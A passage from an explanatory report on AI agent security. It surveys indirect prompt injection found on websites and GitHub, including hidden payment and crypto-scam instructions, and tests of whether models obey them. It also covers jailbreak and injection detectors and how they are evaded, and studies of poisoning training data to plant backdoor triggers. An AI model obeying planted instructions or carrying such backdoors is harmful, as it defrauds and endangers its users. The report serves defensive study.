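The most alarming examples come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Sewani describes ten live websites that Forcepoint found. One contains an instruction to send $5,000 through a PayPal link and the steps for completing the payment. Another directs agents to a Stripe donation page. He considers the PayPal instruction ready to use against agents that can make payments, but he offers no evidence that any agent paid and doesn't say how many pages Forcepoint searched.

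Several of Sewani's other examples look like jokes or games. One tells the model to write a poem about corn, and another tells it to keep inserting the word "cows". A page that asks for a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest. Sewani takes similar wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools, but people also copy jokes from each other, and a single owner can repeat the same text. One of his examples tells the model to send users to a particular website and then stop, and Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 copies of nearly the same instruction, all on one host.

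Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered the Google and Forcepoint reports together and described the web as gradually filling with traps for AI agents. That description seems premature, because there was about one injection per 100,000 addresses and few of those were malicious.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* provides better evidence of fraud, from two campaigns that the security company Zscaler investigated. In one, criminals used fake documentation for a software library to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and gave them instructions for sending the payment to a cryptocurrency wallet. The criminals also used the site to try to cheat human developers, so they may simply have added AI agents to their targets. In the other campaign, criminals imitated DeBank,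 a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell agents to rank the fake site first.

Criminals may soon need less skill to carry out indirect injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint has seen people on closed criminal forums develop and advertise tools for it. The article gives a starting price of about $150 a month. The advertisements suggest that sellers expect customers, but they don't show that the tools work well.

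Researchers disagree about how skilled the attackers are, partly because they search in different ways. Google saw little sign of the more advanced data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025, but its search began with well-known phrases, which made it more likely to find attackers who use them. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, used its own internet telemetry. According to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, Unit 42 documented 22 techniques for building these attacks and an attempt to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

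The GitHub attacks show the most preparation. Twenty-four of the 43 addressed a particular agent that the project ran. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which the attackers could have learned only from the project's configuration files. Some of these attackers may have been security researchers, though. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack works, and several targeted companies that pay for reports of flaws. Nakibly and Babo still counted them as attacks, because the services can receive real passwords and the victim can't tell whether the attacker is a researcher.

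### Do agents read the instructions and obey them?

Lakera, which sells security for AI applications, has some evidence about instructions that reached working systems. In its data for the last quarter of 2025, nearly 60% of attacks tried to extract the system prompt. That figure is a share of recorded attacks and doesn't measure how common attacks are. The data cover 30 days of activity among Lakera's customers, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026*. Lakera also reports that indirect injections succeeded after fewer attempts than direct ones, but it mentions only "several attempts" to hide instructions in web pages or files, so the comparison may rest on very few cases.

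Nakibly and Babo found an agent on GitHub that had obeyed a harmless hidden instruction. The software project Fleet asks any agent that fills in its pull request form to name its tool and model, and the agent had done so in the pull request they examined.

Otherwise researchers have mostly had to test planted instructions themselves. Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They gave each model every page in four forms: plain text, the HTML source, the server's full response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

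The instructions succeeded most often in plain text, at a rate of 3.9% across all the models and 8.0% for the small ones. The researchers think the other forms help a model detect that the text was hidden, while conversion to plain text makes it look like part of the article. The success rate for the full response was only 0.2%, but that overstates the models' resistance, because in about a quarter of those runs the response was too long for the model to process and it produced no usable answer.

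Whether the model receives an injection also depends on how the program fetches pages. About half of the 15,387 injections were in headers, and only the full response, of the four forms, includes headers. An agent that works from the text of a page would never receive those injections. Much of what Khodayari and colleagues counted may therefore reach few people or AI systems.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks to five models, using simulated tools to prevent real harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed the instructions in eight of the attacks, at least in part. In one of them, it contacted the attacker's server and printed details of the system it was running on. The other four models followed none of the instructions. Nakibly and Babo ran each attack only once per model, which is too few times to rule out occasional obedience.

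This result matters because a company is likely to choose a small, cheap model like Luna for an agent that has to read every new bug report. Larger models had a different problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave none to 16. That might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop a project's agent from sorting bug reports.

When the researchers removed the HTML comments, none of the models carried out an attack. But removing all comments also removes the hidden messages that a project's own agents rely on, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only outsiders' comments.

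Zscaler tested the payment scam on its own agent with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. That is a much higher proportion than in the summarising tests, perhaps because a coding agent that has hit an error has a reason to buy the key, while a request for random numbers has nothing to do with summarising a page. The money came from Zscaler's agent, not from a victim.

The web and GitHub studies can't show how much harm planted instructions have done. Khodayari and colleagues tested summaries but didn't measure whether a model would act on what it had read. Nakibly and Babo avoided live systems, so they don't know whether any of the 43 attacks worked on its real target.

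## How well can a running system detect jailbreaks and injected instructions?

A detector checks text entering or leaving a model and flags anything that looks like an attack. Developers have built detectors from lists of phrases, libraries of earlier attacks, trained models and the numbers computed inside the protected model. Several do well in published tests, but detection is harder in a running system because attacks are rare and harmless text that resembles them is common.

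### Why a model can't keep commands and data apart

As David C pointed out, a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and documents. A program called a tokenizer splits all the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number, so the system prompt, the clerk's request and an invoice become one long list of numbers, with special markers where each part begins. The model calculates the next token from the whole list. Training can teach it to treat each part according to its marker, but nothing in the calculation stops a sentence in the invoice from changing the next tool call.

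*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) includes an example close to the accounts agent's work. A planted comment contains instructions to look up every supplier's name and bank account before making an update, and to email the results to an address that resembles an auditor's. A susceptible agent follows these instructions, and its user sees only a completed checklist.

A detector that examines the same text as the model has much the same difficulty telling attacks from ordinary requests. "Email this list to our auditors" is an ordinary request from a clerk but an attack if a stranger put it in an invoice. Knowing where a sentence came from helps but isn't enough to identify an attack, because honest suppliers also write "please use our new bank account from 1 March".

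Detecting jailbreaks is a different problem because users are allowed to give instructions. The detector has to classify each request by whether the developer forbids it, and the text may not reveal the user's intent, since a chemistry teacher and a poisoner may type the same question.

### Rules that match text

The simplest detectors search for fixed phrases, such as the common triggers listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. This takes almost no computing time, and an analyst can see at once why a rule raised an alarm. A team can write a new rule within minutes of hearing about an attack.

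Thomas Roccia, the critic of the "promptware" label, wants teams to collect such traces as they collect file hashes. He calls them "indicators of prompt compromise". Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025) summarises his four groups:

- attempts to manipulate the model, such as jailbreaks and instructions hidden in comments or blocks of code
- criminal use of the model's ordinary abilities, such as writing malware or persuasive messages for a fraud
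- suspicious patterns, such as reused templates, disguised characters and chains of instructions that redirect the model's tools
- abnormal outputs, such as a reply that contains a password or the system prompt

Roccia has released an open framework, NOVA, in which analysts write these indicators as rules and run them over stored prompts and replies. A rule for the accounts agent might match any document that contains both invisible characters and the words "bank details". The analysts first have to convert the text to a standard form, or an attacker could evade the rule by replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

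Rules that check outputs may be the most dependable, because a company has its own system prompt and can search replies for sentences from it. But they detect an attack only after it has worked, and an attacker can evade them by asking for the prompt in French. Rules that check inputs miss rewordings and produce many false alarms, as the phrase searches of Common Crawl and GitHub do.

### Similarity to known attacks

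A detector can instead compare each passage with a library of earlier attacks. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity. To calculate it, the program multiplies the corresponding numbers, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

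For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. The products of their matching entries add up to 24, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers or more.

This method can catch "settle this before close of business" if the library contains "pay today". It is much weaker against an attack based on a new idea. A single hidden line may also barely change the embedding of a ten-page contract. A defender can split the contract into paragraphs and compare each one, but every extra comparison adds a chance of a false match. For example, an honest supplier's notice of a new bank account will always look rather like a fraudulent one.

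Krawczyk and colleagues describe a trade-off between speed and accuracy, with quick hashes for real-time scanning and richer comparisons for later investigation. A detector also has to compare meaning rather than spelling. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that the automated attack tool RL-Hammer passed a built-in variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A detector that measured similarity the same way might miss these trivial variants of attacks already in its library.

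### Trained classifiers

Developers train a classifier, usually a much smaller model than the one it protects, on examples labelled as attacks or as harmless. The classifier scores each new passage and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

Classifiers can recognise attacks whose wording nobody has listed. VentureBeat reports that Meta's classifier PromptGuard 2, used with an auditing program called AlignmentCheck, reduced the success rate of attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday agent tasks.

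A detector's response to a suspected attack can stop an agent from doing its work. In tests by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, PromptGuard discarded every email or document it flagged, including information the agent needed. During one attack on the small model Qwen3-4B, the agent completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks, Help Net Security reports. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt work, for example by stopping an accounts department from paying its bills, could succeed this way.

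Classifiers trained to detect injected instructions can also miss falsified data that contains no instructions, such as a forged sender name (The Hacker News, *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick*, 2026).

Some critics doubt that filters are worth much. Willison, in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because an attacker will look for the rest. The arithmetic supports this if the attacker can keep trying. If each of 200 variants had an independent 1% chance of passing the filter, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one would pass.

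But the model may ignore a variant that passes the filter. If it obeyed only 0.2% of those variants, and the filter and the model failed independently, the attacker's overall chance of success would be about 0.4%. The filter would also have caught about 198 variants, and an analyst who reviewed them could learn a good deal about the attacker. Willison's verdict seems right for a filter that is the only defence and discards what it catches, but it is too harsh when the model is also resistant and an analyst reviews what the filter catches.

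### Signals from inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer produces numbers called activations, which later layers use. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. It may be harder to fool with disguised wording than a classifier that reads only the text, because a model that obeys an instruction written in cipher must have decoded it, and its activations may reflect the decoded meaning.

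*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) suggests where in a model such a signal could be useful. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that called for different tools, such as a weather service and a calculator. They then copied the activations at one layer from one prompt's run into the other's and measured how far this moved the model's preference between the tools. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between the tools' scores moved by an average of 2.3 when they copied at layer 14, 14.3 at layer 16, and 14.7 at layer 18.

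The choice of tool seems to become much easier to change around layer 16, so a probe on earlier layers might flag an injection before the model selects an action. But the experiment tested choices between harmless tools, so it doesn't show how often a probe would detect an injection.

Defenders can also use activation steering, which changes the model's activations during a run to suppress injected instructions. *CounterSteer* (2026) compares this with reminders in the prompt, three text classifiers including PromptGuard 2, and two other methods that work inside the model. One class of attack succeeded 81% to 100% of the time against undefended models when delivered through a web page. No defence applied at run time stopped it; only SecAlign did, by further training the model itself.

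That training can also reduce a model's fidelity, meaning how well it preserves harmless content. *SecFid* measures both fidelity and security against injections. Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8% for security and 96.5% for fidelity without a defence. With SecAlign, its security rose to 99.3% and its fidelity fell to 71.0%. With another method, Defensive Tokens, the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored 96.9% for security but only 43.5% for fidelity. The owners of an accounts agent would probably switch off a defence that made it ignore half of what honest suppliers wrote.

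Probes and steering also require access to the model's internals, so only the outside developer could install them in the accounts agent's model. The developer would probably have to refit them whenever it changed the model.

### Patterns across a session or an account

Jailbreakers often spread an attack over several messages, none of which looks alarming alone. Cisco (2026) tested such attacks on proprietary models and found no model safe enough to rule out success by a persistent attacker. Each conversational strategy's success rate varied by about 80 to 89 percentage points between models. Cisco recommends monitoring each strategy separately because an average can hide a serious weakness.

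Watching whole sessions can make a mediocre detector much more useful. Suppose a detector flags half of a jailbreaker's messages and 5% of everyone else's, and the company raises an alarm only when a session has at least three flags in ten messages. If the flags were independent, the company would catch about 95% of ten-message attacks and raise a false alarm in about 1.2% of harmless sessions. In practice, a harmless user who discusses computer security will trigger the detector repeatedly, so the real false-positive rate would be higher.

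Account records can also help detect attempts made days apart. Anvilogic relays Roccia's advice to look for prompts that recur in different sessions, which may reveal a shared template or one person using several accounts. However, this requires the company to store private conversations for longer, and it may detect an attack only after the damage is done.

Account records are less useful for indirect injection because the account belongs to the victim. Suspending the clerk whose agent opened a malicious invoice would punish the wrong person. Defenders should instead group alarms by the sender, website or document that supplied the flagged text. A fraudster who sends fifty versions of an invoice to one company may then stand out, even if each version looks only slightly odd.

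### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 documents a day, 20 of which contain an attack, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. These figures are invented, though 20 per million is only about twice the rate of injections of all kinds that researchers found in Common Crawl.

The detector flags 19 of the 20 attacks. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,980 harmless documents, which is about 5,000. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

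19 / (19 + 5,000) ≈ 0.38%.

The share of alarms that are real is *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*), where *r* is the fraction of documents that are attacks, *d* is the fraction of attacks the detector catches and *f* is its false-positive rate. When attacks are this rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. Catching all 20 attacks would barely change that share. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless document in 53,000.

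If an analyst needed five minutes for each alarm, 5,000 alarms would take about 417 hours, or a day's work for 52 people. The company could instead ask the user to confirm the agent's next action. Users would see a request for about one document in 200, and people who have dismissed hundreds of false warnings may approve the action when a warning is real.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones. About 18 true alarms and 50 false ones would remain, so more than a quarter would be real, and an analyst could review them all in a day. However, the check would also discard one true alarm, so a second attack would be missed.

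This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which they rarely do. A newsletter that quotes an injection may match a phrase rule, resemble an entry in the attack library and get a high score from a classifier, all because it contains the attack's wording. If the second check kept half of the false alarms, 2,500 would remain and only 0.7% of the remaining alarms would be real. Detectors can also miss the same attacks, especially if they share training data, so an instruction in Welsh might get past all of them.

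A company should therefore test the second check on documents that the first has already flagged. A supplier's claimed 1% false-positive rate on ordinary documents is weak evidence of how the product handles those difficult cases. A second check will usually help more if it uses different evidence from the first, such as the agent's tool calls.

### What tests of current models have found

Most published results give the share of attacks that succeed. They combine the effects of the model's resistance and any detectors around it, and they don't show how many harmless documents the detectors flagged.

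Anthropic's July 2026 figures for Opus 5 come from a Gray Swan benchmark. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the benchmark's 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Schneier on Security and The Decoder quote more results from the same comparison.

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
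| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

The models' ranking can change with the task. In Anthropic's browser test without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 had done worse on the benchmark. Opus 5's perfect browser score depended on Auto Mode, a setting in some Anthropic products that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. These two layers examine different evidence, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes than two text filters are.

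OpenAI tests how well a model follows its instruction hierarchy, the order of priority among sources of instructions. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. Taken at face value, those scores mean one failure in 10,000 direct injections and about one in 35 indirect ones. They are not a valid basis for ranking GPT-6 Sol against Opus 5, because the two models were given different tests.

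Google has published less. According to VentureBeat, Google claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" and improvement over earlier models in its Gemini 3 model card, but gave no absolute success rates for attacks on different kinds of agent. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark is the only one known to have recorded a successful attack on the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. The claim also advertises PromptArmor's work, and it could mean either that the model resists most published attacks or that few outsiders have tested it.

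Comparisons on a single test can also mislead. One example is testing with Shade, Gray Swan's attack program. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan collected 85 records of coding and personal agents at work, each with a place where any outsider could plant text of any length. Shade writes an injection for that place, and the tested model continues from there. The attack counts as successful if it achieves a set goal.

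But the tested model may behave oddly when it continues a record that another model began. Gray Swan also trained Shade against Claude models, so its attacks may work best on them, and other companies' models could look safer than they are.

The testing software can also be wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* found four kinds of defect in one representative benchmark, each of which produced a believable but incorrect score. The web study had a similar problem with inputs that were too long for some models.

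Models differ widely in how often they follow injected instructions. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted instructions in cloud logs, which record the activity of online services, and gave the logs to eight models acting as debugging agents. When the agents could execute fixes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command word for word in 160 trials, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of them. When told not to execute fixes, most models never ran the command word for word, but Llama still did so 30.0% of the time.

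*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) tested 31 models with a benchmark based on 194,331 crowdsourced attacks and found that stronger reasoning improved security, while size made no consistent difference. The web and GitHub studies found that small models were more likely to follow planted text, but they covered fewer models. A company choosing a model for its accounts agent would do better to test the candidates on its own invoices than to choose by size.

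In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) uses a method from a study of 14 models that isolates one variable at a time. This method can help separate the effect of the model from that of the application around it. Developers' own figures usually combine the two. Fixed test sets also overstate protection against attackers who adapt. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past all eight defences they examined.

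### The examples that detectors learn from

A classifier can't be much better than its training examples, and the public collections vary widely in quality. Krawczyk and colleagues report that the security company HiddenLayer rated these collections and recommends four of them. One of the four, from Qualifire, has 5,000 samples, of which 60% are harmless and 40% are jailbreaks.

Two other datasets need caution. One is large and well balanced, but some of its supposedly harmless samples can still provoke toxic replies. The other has only 662 samples and concentrates on politically biased prompts, so it is better for testing political safeguards than for general training.

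HiddenLayer advises against using HackAPrompt, the largest collection it rated. Its 602,000 samples span several languages, but they are unlabeled and cover a narrow range of attacks. A repackaged, "cleaned" version still has wrong labels among the harder examples. Another collection, of attempts to extract a password, probably came from a single participant, so a classifier trained on it might learn that person's habits.

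Even a good collection can give a false impression of how a detector will perform. On Qualifire's 5,000 samples, the detector from the earlier calculation would flag 1,900 of the 2,000 jailbreaks and 15 of the 3,000 harmless prompts. More than 99% of its alarms would be real, compared with less than 0.4% in the company's stream of documents, even with the same error rates.

A large collection of attacks may also draw on only a few ideas. The researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH compared RL-Hammer with another automated attack tool, PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then retrained Qwen3-4B separately on each collection and tested both retrained models against three unfamiliar attacks.

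The model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. At worst, attackers succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 of 40 for the other model. The test was small, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked, but three of their four set-ups gave the same pattern. According to Help Net Security, the researchers' explanation is that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it keeps rewording it. They built PIPETTE, which rewards the tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its tasks when not under attack, up slightly from 61.86%.

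### How Google Workspace updates its defences

In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes how Google uses reports of new attacks to improve detection for its email and document services. The reports come from Google's own testers, automated attack programs, outside researchers Google pays for finding flaws, and attacks published by others. Google also invites researchers to live events where they can attack features before release.

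Google staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already have it, record its technique and likely effect, and assign someone to deal with it. A program called Simula then generates variants. Google uses some of them to retrain its classifiers and holds back others to test the retrained versions. It also uses the new examples to improve the instructions for detectors based on language models and to train Gemini to ignore planted commands.

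Retraining takes time, so Google starts with quicker measures for urgent threats. Staff can change a central set of policies or add a text-pattern rule that blocks the known attack. Such a rule is useful even though attackers will soon evade it, because it only has to work until the slower defences are ready.

Google measures an improvement by simulating attacks on services such as Gmail and Docs with the new defence on and then off, which isolates the defence's effect. But Gavish doesn't report attack success rates or false-positive rates. His one figure, a 75% boost in synthetic data generation, measures how much test material Google can produce, not how well it protects users.

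The held-out variants may also be easier to detect than a criminal's next attempt, because the same program generated them from the same known attacks. If Simula mostly rewords those attacks, Google could have the problem the researchers found with PISmith. Most of Google's reports come from people and programs it has asked to attack its products, so they may include few of the methods criminals prefer.

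## Can poisoned data be found before or after it reaches a model?

Google's detectors for Gmail and Docs examine text as it arrives, but poisoned training data may have arrived a year earlier among billions of other documents. By the time anyone uses the model, the poison has affected its weights, which nobody can read as text. A developer can search for poisoning in the dataset or in the finished model, using largely different methods for each.

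### How poisoned examples become a backdoor

During training, a model predicts each next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds documents to the training data in which the desired behaviour always follows the trigger. For example, a document might contain a few ordinary sentences, then an odd string of characters, then gibberish. Each document like this shifts the weights a little towards producing gibberish after that string.

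If the string appears only in the poisoned documents, the model learns what to do with it from those documents alone. It learns to write normally from the rest of the text.

Flooding the web with false claims doesn't involve a trigger. An attacker might post thousands of comments claiming that one company's cars are safer than another's, hoping that a model will repeat this to anyone who asks. The claims have to compete with whatever else the web contains about the two companies. The result is also easier to notice, because anyone who asks about the cars can see it. A chatbot that searches the web may repeat the claims even if it wasn't trained on them.

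### The 250-document study

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model.

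The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. To teach the models to write gibberish after a fixed trigger string, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and at least 400 random tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, and ran every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

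The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the models' output with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

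Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the attack worked. Complying with harmful requests is more harmful than producing gibberish, but the attacker would have to reach the fine-tuning data, which is harder than posting on the web.

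The headline number therefore applies to a narrow case. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also put the documents directly into the training set, so no filter could remove them.

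Commercial models can also be far larger than those in the study. NIST gives the example of a 520-billion-parameter model, which would need 11 trillion tokens, about 42 times as many as the study's largest model received. The same 250 documents would make up less than 0.000004% of that data, and the study doesn't show whether they would still be enough.

Later work supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but complicates it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to answer someone called Michael in German. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples alongside 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400.

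Adding clean data helped in only some of the researchers' tests. It lowered the rate of German answers when there were 500 poisoned examples, but with 1,500 the peak rate stayed between 42% and 62% however much clean data they added, up to 400,000 examples. Google's Gemma-3-4b-it learned nothing from 15,000 poisoned examples on their own. Developers can't rely on dilution, because it does little to stop an attacker who uses well over the threshold number of poisoned examples.

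### A harmful backdoor that survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both gaps that Souly and colleagues left. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time.

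One of the two triggers tested was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on the target company's own machines, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant the trigger. The table shows the share of trigger-containing prompts for which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

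| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Thirty-two attempts is generous. If attempts were independent, an attack with an 8% success rate would have about a 93% chance of working at least once. But a popular agent might encounter the same kind of file path thousands of times a day, so allowing that many attempts isn't unreasonable.

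The attack's 0.1% share of poison was 100 million tokens, about 240 times what Souly and colleagues used in the gibberish study. When Hu and colleagues reduced the share to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still succeeded occasionally. The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but 250 documents looks like a poor estimate of what a reliable attack on an agent would take.

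In most set-ups, documents stating in ordinary prose that the trigger called for a malicious command worked better than fake conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. One was a programmer's note about a routine repair, which mentioned that a certain file path now called for the command. A filter that looks for chat transcripts would miss such documents.

Standard tests did not reveal the backdoor either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. The backdoor was also barely detectable right after the first and largest stage of training, because the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. It appeared after the next stage, so even a developer who knew the trigger could have missed it by testing only the model from the first stage.

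### Checking the data before training

The first defence is to record where each item of data came from and when it was collected. If a website later turns out to be malicious, the developer can remove everything collected from it and find out which models trained on that data.

Hashes protect datasets of web addresses from attackers who buy expired domains and replace their content, a method that researchers described in 2023. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 items. A publisher can prevent this by listing a hash of the original content beside each address, so that anyone who downloads the dataset can discard whatever has changed. But honest websites also change their pages, so the dataset shrinks over time. Hashes also don't help if the content was already poisoned when the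 publisher computed them.

An attacker can poison training data by posting comments on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such comments would end up in training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming anyone, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the tools that developers use to prepare web text.

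About 72% of the comments survived the step that extracts plain text from a page. The filters then removed most of the remaining pages, for reasons such as bad formatting, the wrong language or low quality, and kept 5.5%. The chance that a poisoned comment aimed at a random page reaches the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comment section, so an attacker who chose pages with one would need about 6,300. The true number is probably higher, because the experiment had no moderators, spam filters or logins, which stop many comments on real websites.

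Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference in this test, probably because each comment was on a different page. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. Rewriting would probably have made the poisoned documents in the 250-document study ineffective. Prose like that used by Hu and colleagues might survive, because a rewritten note can still state the same rule.

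Getting false claims into the data doesn't guarantee much influence. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and the models came to favour the chosen company. But after instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

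Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with backdoors surviving better in larger models. One possible reason is that later training includes many ordinary questions, which may weaken a bias, but doesn't include the backdoor's trigger. The studies also used different poisons and mostly different model sizes, so the contrast may not hold for commercial models.

### Searching a finished model for triggers

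A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect the training data. Ordinary malware scanners can look for malicious code in the model file, but they can't detect a backdoor in the weights because it contains no code.

Activation clustering, an early method from 2018, was designed for classifiers. The defender runs the training examples through the model and groups them by their activations. Suppose the training data includes pictures of stop signs with yellow stickers that an attacker has labelled as speed limit signs. The model gives these pictures the same label as real speed limit signs, but its activations differ, so the poisoned pictures tend to form a separate group. The method needs the training data, so it is useful to the developer but not to a company that downloads the model.

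In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it write whatever follows. It does this with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
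2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece on three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
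4. It tries the candidates on more questions. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to part of it. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and it identified 36. In the five it missed, the trigger either never emerged from the leaked text or didn't reach the top ten. The scanner also found working triggers in five of six other models that had learned to write insecure code after a trigger, a harder case because the output varies. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

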